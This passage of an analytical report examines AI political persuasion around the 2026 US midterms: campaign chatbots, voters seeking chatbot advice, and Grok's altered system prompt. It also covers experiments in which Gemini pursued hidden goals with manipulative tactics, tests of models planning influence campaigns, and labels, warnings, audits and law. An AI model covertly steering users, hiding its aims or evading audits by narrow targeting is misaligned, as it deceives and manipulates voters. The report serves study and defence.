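Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both rates could be right if the firm texts each person several times, or if it doesn't count a reply like "stop" as a conversation. Some people talk to its chatbots for hours, though they may already enjoy arguing about politics.

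These figures all come from organisations with a reason to make the technology look successful. The number of campaigns using it is also uncertain, because vendors say their clients prefer not to disclose that they use it. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for over 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number.

The conversations can be useful to a campaign even if they persuade nobody. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often.

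### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

Some voters seek advice from chatbots on their own, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people to start a conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes several voters who consulted chatbots in the spring primaries. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded a ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. He finished the ballot in under half an hour. A Los Angeles voter asked Claude directly whom to vote for, and it declined to say. When she asked for progressive groups' views and for strategic options, it advised voting for the incumbent mayor.

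These stories show that chatbots' answers reached people who were about to vote, and that some used them to decide. They don't show that anyone voted differently as a result, because a newspaper's voter guide might have led the same people to the same candidates.

Some of the advice chatbots give voters is wrong. Matt Lusty, a political consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him because of an endorsement by Donald Trump that did not exist. The day before the 2026 election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Yamil Velez, who worked on the eight-week experiment, thinks they are becoming more accurate and points out that most voters would not otherwise spend hours on research. But he expects them to favour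 candidates who appear more often in the local press and on social media, because those candidates' views are easier to find. This could sway a local race without anyone intending it.

#### How often people ask

The best public figures on how often this happens cover only Claude. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week, shortly before it published the results in mid-October. A later post, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), covers Election Day. The share of US conversations about politics rose sharply between the two:

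| Subject | One week before mid-October | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | over 5% |

In the October sample, about 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. The whole sample had 250,000 conversations, so these percentages represent at most about 25 and 5 conversations and are rough.

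Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released for April and May. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. So about 0.015% of all US conversations were political and ended this way, which is close to Anthropic's later figure, although the definitions differ. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about a fifth compared with 22 states that voted later.

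The share of conversations that seek voting advice can understate this influence, because people use chatbots mostly for other things. If the average user has 100 conversations during a campaign, and one conversation in 10,000 is a request for voting advice, then one user in 100 asks for it, assuming nobody asks twice. The rate of such requests was probably higher near the election, and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini may behave differently.

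Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so they may have little to weigh against a chatbot's answer.

### Changing what chatbots say

Campaigns have noticed that voters consult chatbots. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are expanding brief policy statements on their websites because chatbots pick up the wording and repeat it in their answers. Some also use bullet points, which strategists believe chatbots prefer. This is evidence that campaigns use these tactics, but not that the tactics change chatbots' answers much or win votes.

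A more detailed policy page can help voters, and campaigns have long written for search engines. But someone who asks an apparently neutral assistant may get a campaign's own wording without realising it.

The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers much more directly, because one altered instruction can put the same political claim into many people's conversations. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and afterwards began publishing Grok's prompts.

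The Grok episode shows that a chatbot was used to push a political message and that the message reached people, but not that it changed anyone's views. The message was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, often in public replies on X. An instruction that applied only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

Companies also use system prompts to prevent bias. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company uses the system prompt on its consumer app to instruct Claude to be politically neutral in every conversation. Anthropic also tests whether Claude treats opposing views with equal care, and two of its models scored 95% and 96% in April 2026. Such tests reveal little about how a chatbot will behave if its operator later changes the prompt.

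### Covert operations

A government or political group could run AI accounts that pose as ordinary people and argue with voters. Public evidence of covert operations that persuade people through two-way conversation is limited, and some of it concerns what models can do rather than how anyone has used them.

Anthropic tested its models in simulated conversations with someone trying to run an influence operation through tactics such as fake personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. The company also tested whether models could plan and run a multi-step campaign on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The results are a warning about the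 models' capability, but they do not show that anyone has run such a campaign or that it would persuade people.

The tiny share of Claude conversations found to break Anthropic's election rules is only slightly reassuring, because it leaves out violations the company failed to recognise. A careful operator could also run an open model on private computers, where no developer would see the conversations.

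The Reddit experiment is a well-documented example of covert AI persuasion. The forum's moderators learned of it from the academics who ran it, but an intelligence agency would have no reason to disclose a similar operation.

### Why large effects have not appeared

Even if AI can out-persuade champion debaters, its influence on elections is not yet obvious. Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar case, summed up in a subtitle: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, there should be signs of it, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use the technology, but finds none.

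The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the largest persuasion experiments, is also unsure whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a study.

The figures from Wisconsin support the attention argument. In a state with 3 million voters, a candidate 0.3 points behind would trail by 9,000 votes. At 5 extra votes per 100 conversations, the campaign would need 180,000 conversations to tie. If 0.9% of texts led to a conversation, that would take 20 million texts, or nearly seven for every voter in the state. Converting the rival's supporters would halve the number, since each convert also takes a vote from the other side, but the estimate of 5 votes per 100 conversations is optimistic.

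Attention may become less of an obstacle, however. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, but counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. On this view, today's chatbots are good at one part of persuasion and worse at others, where they could improve. If an AI learned to write opening texts that 5% of people answered, it would need to send far fewer than 20 million texts.

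One reply to Tadepalli is that private conversations leave little public trace. This is more convincing for a company that slants its assistant's answers, which might escape notice for a long time, than for a campaign that texts a million people, whose messages will soon be in the news, as happened in Wisconsin. Secrecy explains why evidence might be missing, but it isn't evidence of a large effect. In the eight-week experiment, where researchers could see every conversation, the hidden arguments barely changed opinion.

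Small shifts can also decide close elections. Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by about 0.3 points, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so polls would not reveal a shift just large enough to decide such a race. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence that AI has not moved elections by many points, but only weak evidence against shifts of a few tenths of a point. Nobody knows whether Cambridge Analytica changed any votes either. Rival campaigns using the same tools might cancel each other out, though experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats.

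The attention argument is weakest when voters ask for help with a contest they know little about. The chatbot already has their attention, and they may not have an existing view to shift. If AI has changed the result of an election, it seems more likely to have been a close judicial race or ballot measure than a contest for president or governor.

Campaigns could measure some of these effects themselves, but comparing people who received texts with people who didn't would probably fail because so few people reply. Suppose a campaign texted a random half of 1.1 million voters, 0.9% of those texted replied, and each conversation made the voter 5 percentage points more likely to turn out. Turnout in the texted half would rise by less than 0.05 points, which is too small to detect with a 95% margin of error of about 0.19 points.

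A better test would randomize only the people who reply. If 10,000 people answered the first text, the campaign could randomly give half of them the chatbot and the other half a link to its website, then compare the two groups' turnout records. The confidence interval for the difference in turnout would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate, narrow enough to detect a 5-point effect.

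## How manipulation is tested for and what reduces it

Turnout records could show whether a campaign's chatbot had worked, but not whether it had manipulated anyone. Testers have tried to detect manipulation by looking for manipulative tactics in what the chatbot writes, and by comparing people's new opinions with those that citizens form after balanced, informed discussion.

### Counting manipulative tactics

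In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either read cards that favoured one side or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model. Two versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, such as moving the person towards the riskier of two funds. One was told not to deceive anyone, and the other was told to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics.

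A second AI model searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the version without that instruction. Each conversation had at least five replies, so if every reply had the same 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, independent of the others, more than a third of people using the version without the instruction would have met at least one.

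The counts from these experiments show how many people who started out against the chatbot's goal ended up on its side:

| Subject | Slanted cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the use of these tactics, but the small rise in converts could be due to chance. A tester who counted only tactics would have expected very different results from the two versions, which look about equally dangerous when only opinions are measured. On health supplements, the manipulative instructions clearly won more converts, and the other version did no better than the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and people found Gemini more repetitive and less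 knowledgeable on that subject.

Some effects extended to money. After talking to the manipulative version, 62% of people staked bonus money on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

These results don't show that manipulation adds little to honest persuasion, because no version of Gemini argued its case openly. Both versions hid their goal, which some philosophers would count as manipulation in itself. The experiments also left out tactics that exploit a particular person's weaknesses. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, but that may be because Gemini turned to those appeals when somebody kept disagreeing.

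The counts of tactics are also rough. The AI judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more often than with the human raters, which suggests that people also find borderline cases hard to classify.

Testing a model in one country may not show how it affects people in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit to an action on health or public policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

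### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes the other approach and uses the deliberative poll as its standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers ask the citizens for their opinions before and after.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a group of the proposals and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

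Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it.

However, the chatbot conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, while the deliberative polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This may be because people in a deliberative poll have to listen to fellow citizens who disagree with them, whereas a chatbot user talks only to the chatbot.

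A chatbot could also score well on this test dishonestly. Suppose a citizens' panel in the tram town moves towards a yes vote after studying the costs. A chatbot that won yes votes by lying about who pays would move opinion in the same direction and so score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results do not imply similar methods, and they do not recommend training models to score well.

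The test may be more useful for monitoring. The six models had similar effects on opinion, so if one company's chatbot began to move people in a different direction from the others, that would be a reason to investigate it.

### Labels and warnings

Many proposed laws would require labels on AI-generated material, but labels have not made it less persuasive in experiments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by an estimated 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0).

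Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversations with 1,500 UK adults. Their chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more and were more willing to see the campaign behind the chatbot punished.

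That is a large reduction, but it depends on the operator revealing its instructions truthfully, which manipulative operators are the least likely to do. The experiment also required everyone to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas in ordinary use some people might see the disclosure and refuse to talk, which would protect them better. Others might stop reading the notices after seeing many of them.

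A general warning can be given without the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a short paragraph to warn people, just before a political conversation with an AI, that language models can sound confident without being balanced and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by an estimated 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable further benefit. People's general trust in AI did not clearly fall.

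The warning probably works, but the figure of 48% is less certain than its interval suggests. The warning reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of the 8.4 points that opinions moved on average without a warning. But the two averages weight topics differently, and some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the experiments had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation. A reduction of between a quarter and a half seems plausible.

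These results are consistent if people resist more when they learn that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, but not when they learn only that it is a chatbot. It is unclear how long a warning would work. Someone who reads one at school might not think of it years later, when a helpful assistant recommends a candidate.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise lowered their odds of being persuaded by AI, but their AI literacy scores did not explain the effect.

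### When resistance makes people less informed

An ideal protection against manipulation would help people reject bad arguments without making them reject good ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a warning that made people more likely to reject good arguments. They instructed ChatGPT to remain truthful while correcting the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves.

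Before talking with the chatbot, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) and cut the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception from 34% to 22%. Those who saw this material wrote more and argued back rather than tuning out.

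If mainstream economists are right about these subjects, the warning left people less well informed. A politician could use the same method to discredit any chatbot that contradicted them, biased or not. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their more neutral warning also makes people reject accurate corrections. Until someone does, it seems safer to show a warning before a conversation with a campaign's chatbot than before every conversation with an assistant.

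### Outside audits

Audits try to catch the operator instead of putting the burden on users, as warnings do. An auditor can send a chatbot the same questions every week, or pose as users with different politics, and check whether its answers change. The evidence for audits is weaker than for warnings, because survey experiments can't show whether the prospect of an audit would deter a company.

An audit could plausibly catch a crude operation. In the eight-week experiment, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. An auditor who read a random 100 of those conversations would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one mention. But ordinary assistants sometimes mention basic income too, so the auditor would need to know what to look for and have an unaltered version of the assistant for comparison.

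A narrower instruction would be much harder to find. If a company told its assistant to favour one candidate only when talking to undecided voters in Arizona, an auditor would have to pose convincingly as such a voter to detect it. Inspecting the system prompt, as the AISPA proposal recommends, would expose such an instruction, but not a slant that came from post-training. A thorough audit would need access to the system prompt and the ability to test the model. Akbulut and colleagues have published their testing materials, so outsiders could run similar tests on other companies' models.

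### What the law covers

Laws on data, advertising and AI each cover part of this problem. The table shows how the main rules of late 2026 would apply to Cambridge Analytica's methods and to a private conversation with a chatbot.

| Rule | Cambridge Analytica | Private conversation with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful AI manipulation | Probably not | Only if significant harm is likely |
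| EU duty to tell users that a chatbot is AI | No | Yes |
| EU rules on political advertising | Yes, if it had targeted Europeans | Possibly, if a campaign paid for the message |
| EU and UK data protection law | Yes | Yes, for the use of personal data |
| US federal law on deceptive business practices | Yes, for its false promise about data | Only if the company deceives consumers |
| US state laws on political chatbots | No | In some states, for campaign chatbots |
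| Companies' own policies | Yes, Facebook's | Yes, but the company enforces them |

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if the technique also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. One example of a manipulative technique in the guidelines is sending highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data, if they lead to significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

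Requiring significant harm excludes a lot of political persuasion. The tram chatbot's false warning about bus fares might change Denise's vote, but a tax of £60 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm. A chatbot that used a stored note about someone's fear of failure to sell them a ruinously expensive course would be a much clearer case of it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that profiling voters could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. This is why the ban would probably not have stopped Cambridge Analytica. The guidelines leave some room for a different result, because they consider how many people a practice affects and allow wider social harms to be added to individual ones.

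The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to begin enforcing the ban in August 2026, when the duty to tell users they are talking to AI also took effect. That duty could stop an AI account from posing as a trauma counsellor, as happened on Reddit, but the experiments on labels suggest it will do little to make an ordinary chatbot less persuasive.

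The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. This category would fit a campaign's chatbot better than the ban does, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. The rules also exempt campaign tools whose output voters never see directly, so they might not have covered Cambridge Analytica's scoring software.

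#### Political advertising and personal data

The EU's rules on political advertising fit what Cambridge Analytica did more closely. They have applied in full since October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Political advertisements must show who paid for them, what they cost and which audience they target. In October 2026 the Commission launched a pilot of a public database of online political advertisements.

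Regulation (EU) 2024/900 also restricts the use of personal data to target these advertisements online. The data must come from the person concerned, who must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Kogan's app took most of its data from quiz-takers' friends without asking them, so that data would have met neither condition.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr read the regulation as not covering AI chatbots. That reading may be too broad, since the regulation's definition of political advertising does not depend on the medium. If a campaign paid a company to put a message into its chatbot's answers, that message could arguably qualify. The definition would be harder to apply to a company that slanted its own assistant without being paid. A public database would also be of little use if the chatbot wrote a different message for each person.

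Data protection law covers both cases only where somebody uses personal data. It would apply if a company used stored memories or guesses about a user's politics to choose its arguments. The Future of Privacy Forum says that EU law also requires companies to use personal data fairly, which rules out using it in unexpected or misleading ways.

A law that kept all personal data out of a chatbot's prompt would protect people's privacy but leave the chatbot almost as persuasive, because personal data added very little to persuasion in the largest conversation experiments.

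#### The United States

The FTC acted against Cambridge Analytica under the federal law on deceptive business practices. That law might also apply to a company that advertised its assistant as neutral while secretly selling political recommendations. It is much less likely to apply to a campaign's own chatbot, because a campaign is not selling a product and the US Constitution strongly protects political speech.

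The state rules that require campaigns to disclose their use of a virtual assistant do not require them to reveal its instructions. President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" addresses political slant more directly, but it applies to AI used by the federal government rather than the chatbots that voters use at home.

### Company policies and risk thresholds

A developer can forbid legal uses of its model and can often see a customer's system prompt. Its policies, such as Anthropic's election rules, can therefore regulate private conversations more directly than most laws do.

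Some developers also set thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and first published results from the Gemini experiments in a report under that framework. The threshold is for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. A model that won over a few more people in a survey about public policy would not meet it, and it is hard to say what test result would.

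In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This is defensible if the main danger is a customer misusing an ordinary model, but it means OpenAI has not publicly promised to hold back a model that reaches a given level of persuasiveness.

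Xinhua reports that EU law now requires makers of the most advanced models to take steps against harmful manipulation, though they still have considerable freedom in how they measure it.

The Facebook affair shows the weakness of relying on companies to enforce their own rules. Facebook banned the commercial use of data from apps like Kogan's, but accepted false promises that the data had been deleted. An AI company would have little reason to enforce a policy against itself if it was slanting the answers. Its policies also would not stop people who run open models themselves.
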